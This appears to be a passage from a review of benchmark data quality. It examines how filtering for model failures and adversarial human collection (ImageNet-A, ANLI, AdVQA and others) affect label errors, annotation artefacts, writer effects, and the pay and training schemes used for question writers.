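Keeping only model failures can produce a set with a high share of wrong labels even when the starting set has few. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the answer most people give. Some of Guo's classifiers were so accurate on it that the strictest filters left between 13 and 36 pictures, and about half of those were mislabelled.

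Guo fitted a curve to the results of filters built from the main group of classifiers, then used it to predict the results for other classifiers. For two other families of classifiers on the same photographs, the predictions were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, but they were worse on new photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection made in the same way as ImageNet, the curve predicted that 46% of the pictures that all 66 classifiers missed would have wrong labels, but the measured share was 67%. The effect went in the same direction in both collections, but the curve fitted to one predicted its size poorly in the other.

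### Where the expected errors did not appear

ImageNet-A has no measurable excess of wrong labels compared with ImageNet, although one would be expected because it was built from photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. Guo had a volunteer judge 200 photographs from this published test without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140, and 10% of those had a wrong label. That is no higher than ImageNet's overall rate of 11.1%, and the margin of error (5–16%) includes ImageNet's 6.5% rate for the 200 classes in ImageNet-A.

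The likely reason is that people went through the photographs that survived ImageNet-A's filter and selected clear pictures of single objects. When Guo applied only a simplified version of the automatic filter to ImageNet's photographs, the share of wrong labels rose from 6.5% to 24.1%. This comparison is only suggestive, because the photographs came from different sources. The 10% is also uncertain. It would be 7% if all 60 undecided photographs were counted as correct, and 37% if all were counted as wrong. The volunteer also missed 4 of 14 wrong labels on test photographs with known answers.

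A second exception is closer to adversarial collection as writers practise it. For AdVQA, people wrote questions about pictures to fool a model. Guo compared it with VQA v2, an ordinary collection of questions about pictures, by measuring how far ten people's answers to each question agreed. A question counted as disputed if no answer came from more than four of the ten. Guo expected more disputed questions in AdVQA but found fewer, 10.5% against 19.2%. At least two other people had checked each AdVQA question, and those that a majority considered impossible to answer from the picture were dropped. Guo suggests that this step removed the ambiguous questions, but proposed this only after seeing the result, and the two collections also use different pictures. Disputed answers are also not the same as wrong ones. Even so, the result is direct evidence that a set written to fool a model can be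 cleaner than an ordinary one.

Wrong labels also affected scores less than their number would suggest. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model misclassified in all 324 crops it tried. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the answers the test accepts. Guo rescored 103 classifiers, counting only the objects the relabellers had found as correct and leaving out images that contained none of ImageNet's classes. The best classifier's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance, and no classifier in the top ten moved more than two places in the ranking.

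The change was small because two larger ones nearly cancelled out. The new labels turned 26% of the classifier's original errors into correct answers, because the old label had been wrong. They also turned 13% of its original successes into errors, because the old label named something that wasn't in the picture. A more lenient method, which accepted both old and new labels, raised the best score by 8 points. That figure overstates the correction because classifiers still got credit for matching wrong labels.

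Filtering also finds hard items, if someone verifies the labels of the items it keeps. At least 50 of the 66 classifiers misclassified each of 5,735 ImageNet photographs, but both relabellings confirmed that only 444 of these (8%) show just the labelled object. Classifiers not used in the filtering averaged 44% accuracy on these 444 photographs, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

### From images to written text

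Guo has announced a companion paper on the answer keys of text tests, but it was still in preparation in November 2026. Without it, the evidence on text comes mainly from audits of only the questions that models got wrong. Such audits can show that many failures are due to the test, but they don't show how common faults are among the questions that models answered "correctly", so they give θ without π or c.

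Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review test questions in their own fields. On four of the six tests, the physicists reviewed only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, which has the same effect as keeping only model failures. On one of these tests, a set of undergraduate problems called UGPhysics, they reviewed 22 failures and attributed 18 to a faulty question or answer key, 3 to the grading, and 1 to the model. The reviewers could see the model's answers, which may have made them more likely to blame the key, but even if several of those 18 judgments were wrong, faulty questions or keys would still account for most of the failures.

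Grading can also turn a right answer into an apparent failure, as Dynabench's 40% rule could with "Paris". One question on PHYBench, another of the six, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading software gave the model no credit. A filter that keeps only model failures would keep this item, even though the question and the key are both sound.

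When many models miss the same question, their answers can also help show whether the question is faulty. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical tests, lists 107 questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. One refers to a figure that isn't in the data. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and summon help, but the answer key has "check the pulse". In a third, a typo has garbled the option that should be correct. The study treats it as a sign of a faulty question when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, but it describes the 107 only as needing review, since no clinician had judged them.

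That caution is justified because models can share a mistake. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) screened out defective problems before treating any failure as a sign of difficulty, and three persistently hard problems remained. On a problem about effective gravity, 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value. On one about the density of water vapour, 21 runs left out the same term. A majority vote among the models could have replaced a correct answer in the key with a wrong one that many runs shared.

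Some researchers now use patterns in models' failures to find faulty questions rather than to build hard tests. Truong and colleagues, in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions on which models' answers had unusual statistics and passed them to experts. Across nine widely used tests, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be faulty. The DatologyAI Team (2026), in *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, checked questions about images. If all 27 of its models failed a question, a stronger model examined it for a wrong key, ambiguity or an unreadable picture. The team discarded 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions, and 42% of its questions on spatial reasoning, mostly because the pictures were too poor. The stronger model can be wrong, and the team deliberately discarded too much rather than too little. But a test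 builder who only filtered for questions that models fail would have kept every question the team treated as suspect.

The formula applies unchanged to text because it uses only counts of items. The direction of the effect should also carry over wherever items with wrong answer keys survive filtering more often than sound ones. Guo's 11.1% and the factor of 1.4 do not carry over.

ImageNet's photographs existed before anyone filtered them, so π was fixed. Writers trying to beat a model compose new items in response to its answers, so π can rise or fall with their skill, care and pay. The number of possible answers also matters. When the filtering classifiers could choose among only 200 of the 1,000 classes, Guo's curve predicted 60.4% wrong labels, but the measured share was 24.1%. ANLI has only three labels, so there is little reason to expect the curve to fit it. The effect on scores may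 differ too. An image classifier often gets undeserved credit by repeating a wrong label, but a model that has to write out a number or a formula will seldom match a wrong key by accident. Undeserved credit would then offset fewer of the points lost to wrong keys, so correcting the keys should raise scores by more than the 1.0 point Guo found.

### Wrong, ambiguous and disputed items

An item can be faulty without having a wrong key. A key is wrong when the question has a definite answer and the key gives a different one. An item is ambiguous when its wording or missing information allows more than one answer. It is disputed when people understand it the same way and still disagree, for example about whether a joke is offensive. A wrong key can be corrected, and rewriting the question can resolve an ambiguity. Neither fix settles a real dispute, because a single key can't represent the disagreement.

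One of ANLI's published examples shows how an ambiguous item can pass verification. The passage says that Greg, answering a survey, "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The writer had to contradict the passage and wrote that Greg gave "some of the information he felt comfortable sharing". The model predicted entailment. The writer's sentence is a contradiction in everyday speech, where "some" suggests "not all", but in logic anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it, so the model was right. Both checkers agreed with the writer, and the example was recorded as a verified model failure.

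Keeping only model failures raises the share of disputed answer keys as well as wrong ones. VQA v2 has ten people answer each question and uses the most common answer as the key. Guo counted a key as disputed if fewer than half of the ten had given it, which was true for 19% of the questions. The share was typically 44% among the questions that a given model failed, and 66% among those that all six models failed. One of these questions asks what a man in a picture is doing. The key is "dissecting worm", which two of the ten people gave. Others wrote "cutting specimen", "science" or "examining", and one model answered "Examining specimen". Some of these answers differ only in wording, so the 66% includes both real disagreement and answers that a sensible grader would accept.

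Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated two of these faults by hand in *RankJudge*. Their test asks language models to compare two conversations, one with a planted flaw, and to say which is worse, where the flaw is and what kind it is. The team read 120 of the 703 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They marked a pair as noise if it didn't match its answer key, for example because it contained a second flaw, and as ambiguous if the flaw fitted more than one category. They found 17 faulty pairs across the two types, concentrated among the pairs that were hardest for the models. The team removed the hardest 5% of pairs as a precaution, but putting them back barely changed the ranking of the models.

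Checkers are much better at removing items with wrong answer keys than at removing ambiguous ones. In a scheme like ANLI's, an item passes if two out of three checkers agree with the writer. The probability of passing is p²(3 − 2p) if each checker independently agrees with probability p. If checkers are right about clear cases 90% of the time, a sound item passes 97% of the time, and an item with a wrong key passes only 3% of the time. An ambiguous item, where each checker is equally likely to agree or disagree with the writer, passes half the time.

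This can leave a set in which most of the remaining faults are ambiguities. Suppose 5% of items have wrong keys and another 5% are ambiguous. Suppose also that the model is 95% accurate on sound items and matches the writer's reading of ambiguous ones half the time. With c at 95% again, the items kept are about 40% wrong keys, 21% ambiguous items and 38% sound ones. After two-out-of-three checking, wrong keys fall to 2%, but ambiguous items still make up 22%, more than four times their original share. ANLI's linguist flagged far fewer than that, so its writers probably produced fewer ambiguous items, or the linguist shared the checkers' readings.

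## What text analysis shows about writers' habits

Checkers see one example at a time, so they can confirm every answer and still miss an annotation artefact that runs through thousands of examples. Researchers find artefacts in the finished text by hiding part of the input from a model, counting which words go with which labels, or keeping some writers' work out of the training data.

### Answering without the passage

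In a partial-input test, a researcher trains a model on the hypothesis or question alone and compares its accuracy with guessing. A reader usually shouldn't be able to tell whether "The man is asleep" is true without the context, so a model that does much better than guessing has found a clue in the wording.

Two teams ran this test on natural language inference, and their results were part of the case for adversarial collection. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67% of SNLI's hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI it scored 52–54%, against 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language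 Inference*, used a neural network and got 69% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. They tested ten datasets, and the largest relative gains over the most common label came on these two, the only ones whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset.

Models given the whole example seemed to rely on the same clues. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set into examples their simple classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three models given whole examples scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second.

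A high partial-input score can come from ordinary knowledge about the world as well as from artefacts. In one dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested, the task was to decide whether the participants in an event were sentient. Their model correctly predicted that "experts" were and "the campaign" wasn't. In another dataset, false hypotheses were more often ungrammatical because software had swapped words in them. Researchers have to look at the words to find out which kind of clue a model used.

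### Counting words

The simplest measure of a word's association with a label is the share of its uses that carry that label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

In Poliak and colleagues' SNLI counts, "sleeping" occurs 108 times, about 95 of them in contradictions. That share is 0.88, compared with about 0.33 for a word unrelated to the label. Gururangan and colleagues used a related measure, pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio of this share to the label's overall frequency. For "sleeping", the ratio is 0.88/0.33, or about 2.6, and its natural logarithm is 0.97.

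Rare words can reach a high share by chance, so they first added 100 to the raw counts. The last column below applies that correction to three words from Poliak's list by adding 100 to each of the three label counts.

| Word | Occurrences | In contradictions | Share | Share after adding 100 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 108 | 95 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Nobody | 52 | 52 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| sleeps | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

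"Nobody" is the surest sign of a contradiction, but "sleeping" moves to the top because it gives away more answers.

SNLI's contexts are photo captions, and most describe someone doing something. The quickest way to contradict such a caption is to write that the person is asleep. For neutral hypotheses, writers often added a reason or purpose, and for entailments they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". They may have picked up some of these habits from the instructions. For a picture of two dogs running through a field, the sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors" and the sample neutral hypothesis had puppies running "to catch a stick". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most typical of entailment.

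### Recognising the writer

Some writing habits are specific to individuals. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three non-adversarial datasets. In one of them, OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 science questions, and one person wrote 24% of them. Adding the writer's identity to each question raised a BERT model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. In CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, a model could identify the most prolific writers from their text.

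In a writer-split test, the team kept all the work of five writers out of the training data, tested the model on that work, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on the writer split for all five groups of writers tested. On CommonsenseQA and MultiNLI, it was lower for some groups and higher for others.

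A drop could also mean that the unseen writers had written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of the examples by each dataset's five most prolific writers, one writer at a time, into the training data while keeping its size the same. If the examples were just hard, seeing a few more should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA and barely changed on MultiNLI, so the models had been learning about the writers in the first two datasets. They may have learned a writer's favourite subjects as well as a style, since someone who writes over a thousand questions probably returns to the same topics.

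### ANLI without its passages

ANLI's creators knew of this work and ran both kinds of test. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa models on each round's test set and on the two older datasets. Random guessing would score about 33%.

| What the model saw | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context and hypothesis | All, including ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |
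| Hypothesis only | All, including ANLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| Hypothesis only | SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 |

In the bottom row, a model that had learned its clues from SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on ANLI. This is good evidence that adversarial collection removed the old clues.

The middle row shows that ANLI's hypotheses contain their own clues to the answer. After training on ANLI, the hypothesis-only model beat guessing by 16 points in round 1 and by 9 in round 3. Nie and colleagues stress that this accuracy falls from round to round, but the full model's accuracy fell much faster. Seeing the passage added 24 points in round 1, 2.6 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3.

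They considered whether the tests were very hard or the training data was bad. A model trained only on ANLI scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so they ruled out bad data and concluded that the tests were too hard for the models of the time. That is reasonable, but it also means that in 2019 a score in the mid-40s on round 3 was hardly any evidence that a model had used the passage. Newer models score well above the hypothesis-only model, which averages 46% over the three rounds. In tests that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran in November 2026, GPT-4o scored 71% and Grok 4.7 scored 78%.

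### Writers the models had not seen

ANLI's test set includes examples from writers whose work never appears in the training data. Nie and colleagues found "negligible differences" between this subset and the whole test set, and concluded that their models did not rely too much on writers' styles.

| Model | Trained on ANLI? | Whole test set | Unseen writers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | 19.8 | 19.9 | +0.1 |
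| RoBERTa | No | 32.8 | 33.7 | +0.9 |
| BERT | Yes | 49.3 | 44.2 | −5.1 |
| RoBERTa | Yes | 53.7 | 49.7 | −4.0 |
| XLNet | Yes | 55.1 | 52.0 | −3.1 |

The 4-point drop on unseen writers' examples is too large to call "negligible". RoBERTa beat guessing by only 20 points on the whole test set, so the drop is a fifth of that margin. The whole test set also includes the unseen writers' examples, which makes the gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers look smaller than it is. If the unseen writers had supplied half the test set, that gap would be 8 points.

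The gap also appears only in models that had trained on a good deal of ANLI. If the unseen writers had simply written harder examples, the other models should have done worse on them too. This check is weak, because those models scored at or below chance, which leaves little room for a difference in difficulty to show. Moving some of the unseen writers' examples into the training data, as Geva's team did, would have been a better test. But all three fully trained models were less accurate on unfamiliar writers' examples, and the most likely reason is that they had learned something about the familiar writers. The effect is much smaller than the one in OpenBookQA.

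### What ANLI's writers did to fool the models

Williams, Thrush and Kiela, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined what the successful examples had in common. A linguist spent several hundred hours reading all 3,200 development examples and tagging what a person would have to work out to reach the right label. The scheme has 40 tags, and one example can have several. Most belong to five groups:

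- numerical: dates, ages and counting;
- basic: negation, comparison, and words with similar or opposite meanings;
- reference: what a name or pronoun refers to;
- tricky: rearranged sentences, implied meanings and wordplay;
- reasoning: outside facts and judgements about what is plausible.

The table gives the percentage of each round's examples with a given tag.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
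|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| Basic | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| of which negation | 5.6 | 9.8 | 15.8 |
| Reference | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Tricky | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 |
| of which wordplay | 2.0 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Reasoning | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
| of which outside facts | 19.6 | 25.6 | 26.5 |
| Ambiguous | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

Williams and colleagues believe that writers tried different strategies and settled on whatever fooled the model they faced. Numbers often fooled the round 1 model, so writers used them. Later models had trained on those examples and handled numbers better, so writers moved on to other strategies.

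The share of numerical examples fell in round 3 because that round was the first to include passages from news, how-to guides and fiction. The linguist tagged 39.7% of the examples based on Wikipedia as numerical, but only 17.2% of those based on news, 10.5% of those based on how-to guides and 3.5% of those based on fiction. Round 3's 200 Wikipedia examples work out at about 40% numerical, the same as in round 1, so writers were still beating the model with numbers when the passages were full of dates.

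The changes between rounds 1 and 2 are better evidence that writers adapted, because both rounds used the same kind of passages. Negation rose from 5.6% to 9.8% and wordplay from 2.0% to 5.7%, while the small fall in numerical examples could be chance. But the development sets contain only examples that fooled the model, so writers may have tried wordplay more often, or the new model may have gotten it wrong more often. Finding out which happened requires a record of every attempt or an experiment that randomly assigns writers to different models.

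The wordplay figures also depend heavily on one person's judgement. A second linguist tagged 300 of the examples again, and the two agreed about wordplay on 97% of them, mainly because both left nearly every example untagged. One used the tag eight times and the other five, and the agreement rate implies that both tagged only about two of the same examples. They were much more consistent about numbers, where one used the tag 94 times and the other 112, with about 86 examples in common.

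Some of the tricks have little to do with understanding a passage. One passage mentions a wrestling show called *Raw*, and the writer's contradiction was "Raw is not an anagram of war". Another writer rearranged an author's initials into the word "loam". A third wrote that another individual "laid waste to" a journalist who had been assassinated, and explained that the model probably didn't know the phrase. The *Raw* example also complicates the partial-input results. Anyone can see that the statement is false without reading the passage, so a hypothesis-only model that labels it a contradiction has not necessarily used an artefact.

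The full coding also found more quality problems than the first review, which had flagged 3–4% of examples. In round 3, the linguist marked 7.6% of examples as ambiguous and disagreed with the answer key on another 2.2%. Ambiguity became more common with each round, as one would expect if checkers let through about half of the ambiguous examples. The new types of passage in round 3 may also have contributed.

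Williams and colleagues compared eight models on each type of example. The best, ALBERT-XXLarge, labelled 63% of the development examples correctly. It gave the right label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical examples and 0.56 on tricky ones. Negation, rearranged sentences, outside facts and pronouns were common in the data but stayed hard, so a lack of training examples probably wasn't the cause. All eight models date from 2020 or earlier, and the ranking may differ for current ones.

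### How a successful trick becomes a clue

A filter that keeps only the examples a model gets wrong can reverse an old artefact. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "not", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. The target model has learned to label every such hypothesis a contradiction, so it gets 80 right and 20 wrong. The filter keeps only those 20, so in the filtered data a hypothesis containing "not" is never a contradiction.

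Feedback then strengthens the new pattern. A writer sees that a true statement containing "not" fooled the model, and writes 60 more like it. Of the 80 surviving examples with "not", 70 are now entailments, so p(entailment | not) is 0.88, as high as p(contradiction | sleeping) in SNLI. All 80 may have correct labels, so checkers would have no reason to reject them. A bonus for each verified failure encourages this repetition, since the sixtieth use of a trick pays as well as the first. Gururangan and colleagues warned of the first half of this process in 2018, noting that deleting SNLI's contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in examples with the other two labels, creating a new artefact.

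The length of ANLI's hypotheses seems to be a real example of such a reversal. The table gives the average number of words, as counted by Williams and colleagues.

| | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 7.4 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| MultiNLI | 9.7 | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| ANLI | 11.4 | 9.4 | 10.3 |

Neutral hypotheses are the longest in both ordinary collections but the shortest in ANLI. ANLI would mislead a model that had learned to treat length as a sign that a hypothesis is neutral, and a model trained on ANLI could learn the opposite rule.

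Numbers also help predict an example's label. In round 1, 46% of the numerical examples are contradictions and only 17% are neutral. A rule that answers "contradiction" when the linguist tagged an example as numerical and "neutral" otherwise would be right for 45% of the development examples in round 1, 41% in round 2 and 37% in round 3. RoBERTa's hypothesis-only scores on the test sets fall similarly, from 50% to 46% to 43%. A model doesn't have access to the tags, and the linguist used the numerical tag only when the number mattered to the answer, which may naturally be less common in neutral examples. But a number in the hypothesis is easy to detect. Nie and colleagues found numbers in 30% of round 1's hypotheses, compared with 8–9% of MultiNLI's.

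In ANLI, most of the old clues seem to have become useless rather than reversed, while new ones appeared. If most had reversed, a hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI would have scored well below 33%. That happened only in round 2, where it scored 29.4%. It scored 33.1% on the round 1 test set, even though a model trained on the same two datasets had gotten every example in that set wrong.

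### Newer models and AI-written text

Recent work supports the view that ANLI gives away less than ordinary collections do. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from test examples and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

People find many such examples impossible to label, but the examples still contain words such as "not" and "because". Every model that answered directly kept 36–72% of its advantage on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI.

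Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether the models might have memorised MultiNLI, an older and widely copied dataset. They found no sign that models handled examples better when the text had appeared in their training data. They also tested 368 new examples that no model could have seen. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on examples in MultiNLI's style than on examples written to avoid its best-known clues. When they instead removed the small words that carry those clues, the advantage reversed.

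These results show that clues in the wording matter, but they can't isolate the effect of adversarial collection. ANLI's passages are longer than MultiNLI's and cover different subjects, and other AI models wrote most of the new examples. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much of its advantage on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%), though the test covered only 400 examples per task.

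In a second audit, *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on much cruder clues. It used six features of a text, such as its length and its number of negations and hedging words. They measured how well it ranked correct statements above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.64 on MultiNLI, 0.59 on SNLI, and lower still on ANLI. The six features can't capture clues in particular words or topics, so a low score is compatible with the clues that RoBERTa detected.

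Writers who draft with AI could bring shared habits back into the data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) ran the partial-input test on examples written by three language models and found artefacts in the examples from all three. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models leave similar clues. Shared clues would weaken the writer-split test, because if the training writers and the unseen writers draft with similar models, a system can do well on the unseen writers by learning the models' habits.

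## Experiments and cases on pay, training and feedback

ANLI's writers seem to have repeated the tricks that worked, but we can't tell from their finished text how much their pay influenced this. Writers who get a bonus each time the model fails earn the same for a hard question, an ambiguous one or one with a wrong answer key, unless a checker catches the flawed ones. A simple calculation shows which of these benefits the writer most. Several experiments have tested other ways to get people to write hard questions.

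### What a bonus rewards

Suppose a writer is paid only for model failures, at $1 each. A hard question with a correct answer key takes ten minutes to write and beats the model 30% of the time. An ambiguous question takes four minutes, and the model picks the reading the writer didn't intend half the time. A question with a wrong key takes two minutes, and the model disagrees with the key 95% of the time. If there are checkers, two out of three must agree with the writer, which, as calculated earlier, passes about 97% of sound questions, 50% of ambiguous ones and 3% of those with wrong keys.

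| | Questions per hour | Model disagrees with key | Bonus per hour, no checking | Bonus per hour, every failure checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, right key | 6 | 30% | $1.80 | $1.75 |
| Ambiguous | 15 | 50% | $7.50 | $3.75 |
| Wrong key | 30 | 95% | $28.50 | $0.86 |

Without checkers, writing questions with wrong answer keys pays about 16 times as well as writing hard questions. If the collectors check every failure, wrong keys become the writer's worst choice, but ambiguous questions become the best and still pay twice as well as hard ones. If the collectors check only a random sample, wrong keys remain the best choice until they check about 88% of failures.

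Collectors can make hard questions the most profitable ones to write in two ways. They can ask checkers whether each question is ambiguous, which works here if the checkers reject more than three-quarters of the ambiguous ones. They can also deduct money for each rejected failure. With these numbers, 55 cents is enough, because a writer of ambiguous questions has nearly four failures rejected per hour and a writer of hard questions has almost none.

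A better target model makes the problem worse. If hard questions beat the model only 5% of the time, an honest writer earns 29 cents an hour from them, a third of what wrong answer keys would earn even if checkers reviewed every model failure. Small lapses in care then become relatively more profitable.

These numbers are invented, and few writers set out to cheat. But a writer who tries several approaches in good faith will probably return to the one that paid. Collectors can also dismiss people whose questions often fail checking, which costs a writer far more than losing a bonus.

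Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, paid writers a bonus for questions that were both difficult and clear. The 22 writers, most of whom had degrees or experience in literature or teaching, wrote multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. For each question, five people had 45 seconds each to find the answer, and three to five others read the whole text without a time limit. The writer earned the bonus if most of the hurried readers were wrong and most of the careful readers were right. The careful readers also judged whether each question had a single best answer, and the team dropped questions that most of them considered ambiguous or unanswerable.

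The team used no target model because models did so badly on long texts in 2021 that their failures would have given writers no useful information. The team also worried that questions aimed at one model would make a poor test for others. Under this scheme, writers earn nothing by marking a wrong answer as correct, since careful readers would disagree. The readers' majority vote determined the final answer key and overruled the writer on about 4% of questions.

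The hard half of the questions still had slightly more quality problems than the easy half. The majority vote of new readers matched the answer key on 89.1% of a sample of hard questions and 97.0% of easy ones. Some of that gap may reflect real difficulty, but individual checkers had also rated the hard questions as clear slightly less often (92.8% against 95.1%). The procedure cost $9.10 per question, roughly nine times the cost of an ANLI example, but the reading task was much longer.

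### Teaching writers and selecting them

A bonus is only one way to get harder questions. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested others in a randomised experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Every writer read a short passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four possible answers. None of them faced a target model, so this was ordinary collection, and it shows how much training and selection can do without one. The team assigned writers at random to one of four procedures:

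- Baseline: writers only wrote questions, for $3.50 a pair.
- Justification: writers also explained in one to three sentences how a reader would reach the answer and what made the question challenging, for $4 a pair.
- Expert feedback: writers took a tutorial and then went through three small practice rounds. Three experts graded their questions for clarity, creativity, how closely someone had to read the passage and how tempting the wrong answers were. Writers received their scores along with their best and worst questions. The top 80% moved on after each round, with bonuses of $5, $7 and $10.
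- Crowd feedback: this worked the same way, except that experts graded only the tutorial and the first practice round. The best fifth of the writers then graded the others.

Each procedure produced about 1,500 questions. Ten people answered each of 500 questions from each procedure. The team used some of those answers, together with the question writer's, to decide the correct answers, and used the rest to estimate human accuracy. It also tested two models trained on other reading questions, RoBERTa and the stronger UnifiedQA. The gap is human accuracy minus model accuracy, in percentage points. Test builders want a large gap because it means people can answer questions that models can't.

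| | Baseline | Justification | Crowd feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | $1.75 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $3.76 |
| Human accuracy, all sampled questions | 95.9% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| Gap with RoBERTa, all sampled questions | 8.7 | 8.9 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| Gap with UnifiedQA, all sampled questions | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Gap with RoBERTa, unanimous questions | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
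| Gap with UnifiedQA, unanimous questions | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

On questions with a unanimous key, expert feedback roughly doubled the gap for both models. But across all sampled questions, UnifiedQA's gap was no larger than at baseline, because the questions had become harder for people too. Only 58% of the expert-feedback questions had a unanimous key, compared with 71% at baseline. Writers who learn to make questions subtle apparently also write more questions that readers disagree on. UnifiedQA's doubled gap is also based on few errors, since the model got about 20 of the 271 unanimous expert-feedback questions wrong, compared with 13 of the 340 at baseline.

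Written justifications didn't help. When Nangia and colleagues read 100 of them, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Writers earned an extra 50 cents per pair for a justification, whatever it said, so careful justifications might still be useful.

Crowd feedback produced questions that were nearly as hard for RoBERTa as those from expert feedback, but on the unanimous questions, UnifiedQA came closer to human accuracy than it had at baseline. The likely reason is unreliable grading. Agreement on the grades, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.65 among experts and 0.33 among crowdworkers. Difficulty under crowd feedback also rose most after the first practice round, which experts had graded. Crowd grading wasn't cheaper either, since the expert-feedback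 questions cost $4.23 each, including the experts' time.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the whole procedures, but not to isolate the effect of each part. Only 20% of the people who completed the tutorial qualified for the final writing round, so the experts may have taught people to write harder questions through feedback, or may just have selected those who already could. To separate the two effects, the team would have needed a group that experts graded and selected without giving feedback.

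The harder questions also had longer answer options, averaging 9.1 words under expert feedback and 3.7 at baseline, where writers more often copied a word or two from the passage. But 15% of the expert-feedback questions were generic, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% at baseline, so the difficulty seems to have come more from subtle answer options than from original questions. The expert-feedback questions also gave models less to exploit, since RoBERTa scored 52% on them when it saw the passage and options but not the question, compared with 70% on the baseline questions.

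Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, found a similar gain in natural language inference. They divided 121 crowdworkers into three groups, matched on the quality of their pre-test work. One group wrote hypotheses as usual for five weekly rounds. For the other two, linguists studied each round's data and banned the words that had become most typical of each label. They also offered bonuses of 5 to 10 cents for trying a particular challenge, such as using no words from the context. One of these groups could discuss the work with the linguists in a chatroom.

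Models were about 5 points less accurate on data from the groups with linguists, and the chatroom made no measurable difference. Writers earned the bonus for attempting a described kind of difficulty, so they couldn't get it just by being wrong in a way that confused a model. Checkers agreed with about 90–91% of the labels, compared with 94% in the ordinary group, which the team attributed to harder examples.

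Neither experiment found that the harder data was better for training. Parrish and colleagues saw no improvement on data from other sources. When Nangia and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on the others, no set stood out, though 1,500 questions may be too few to show a benefit.

### Suggestions from a language model

Collectors can give writers a draft question instead of training them. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) built generative annotation assistants, models that suggest a question for the writer to accept, edit or ignore. Crowdworkers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it and marked each answer in the text. The team randomly assigned them to one of 20 settings and collected 2,000 checked questions in each. In the adversarial settings, writers saw the target model's answers and earned a bonus for each verified failure.

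The settings varied in whether the assistant was trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA (a set of questions that people had written to beat three earlier models) or both. They also varied in whether the software started with the assistant's most probable questions, those on which the target model's answer was furthest from the intended one, or those on which the target model was least confident. In six settings, the software also suggested the answer.

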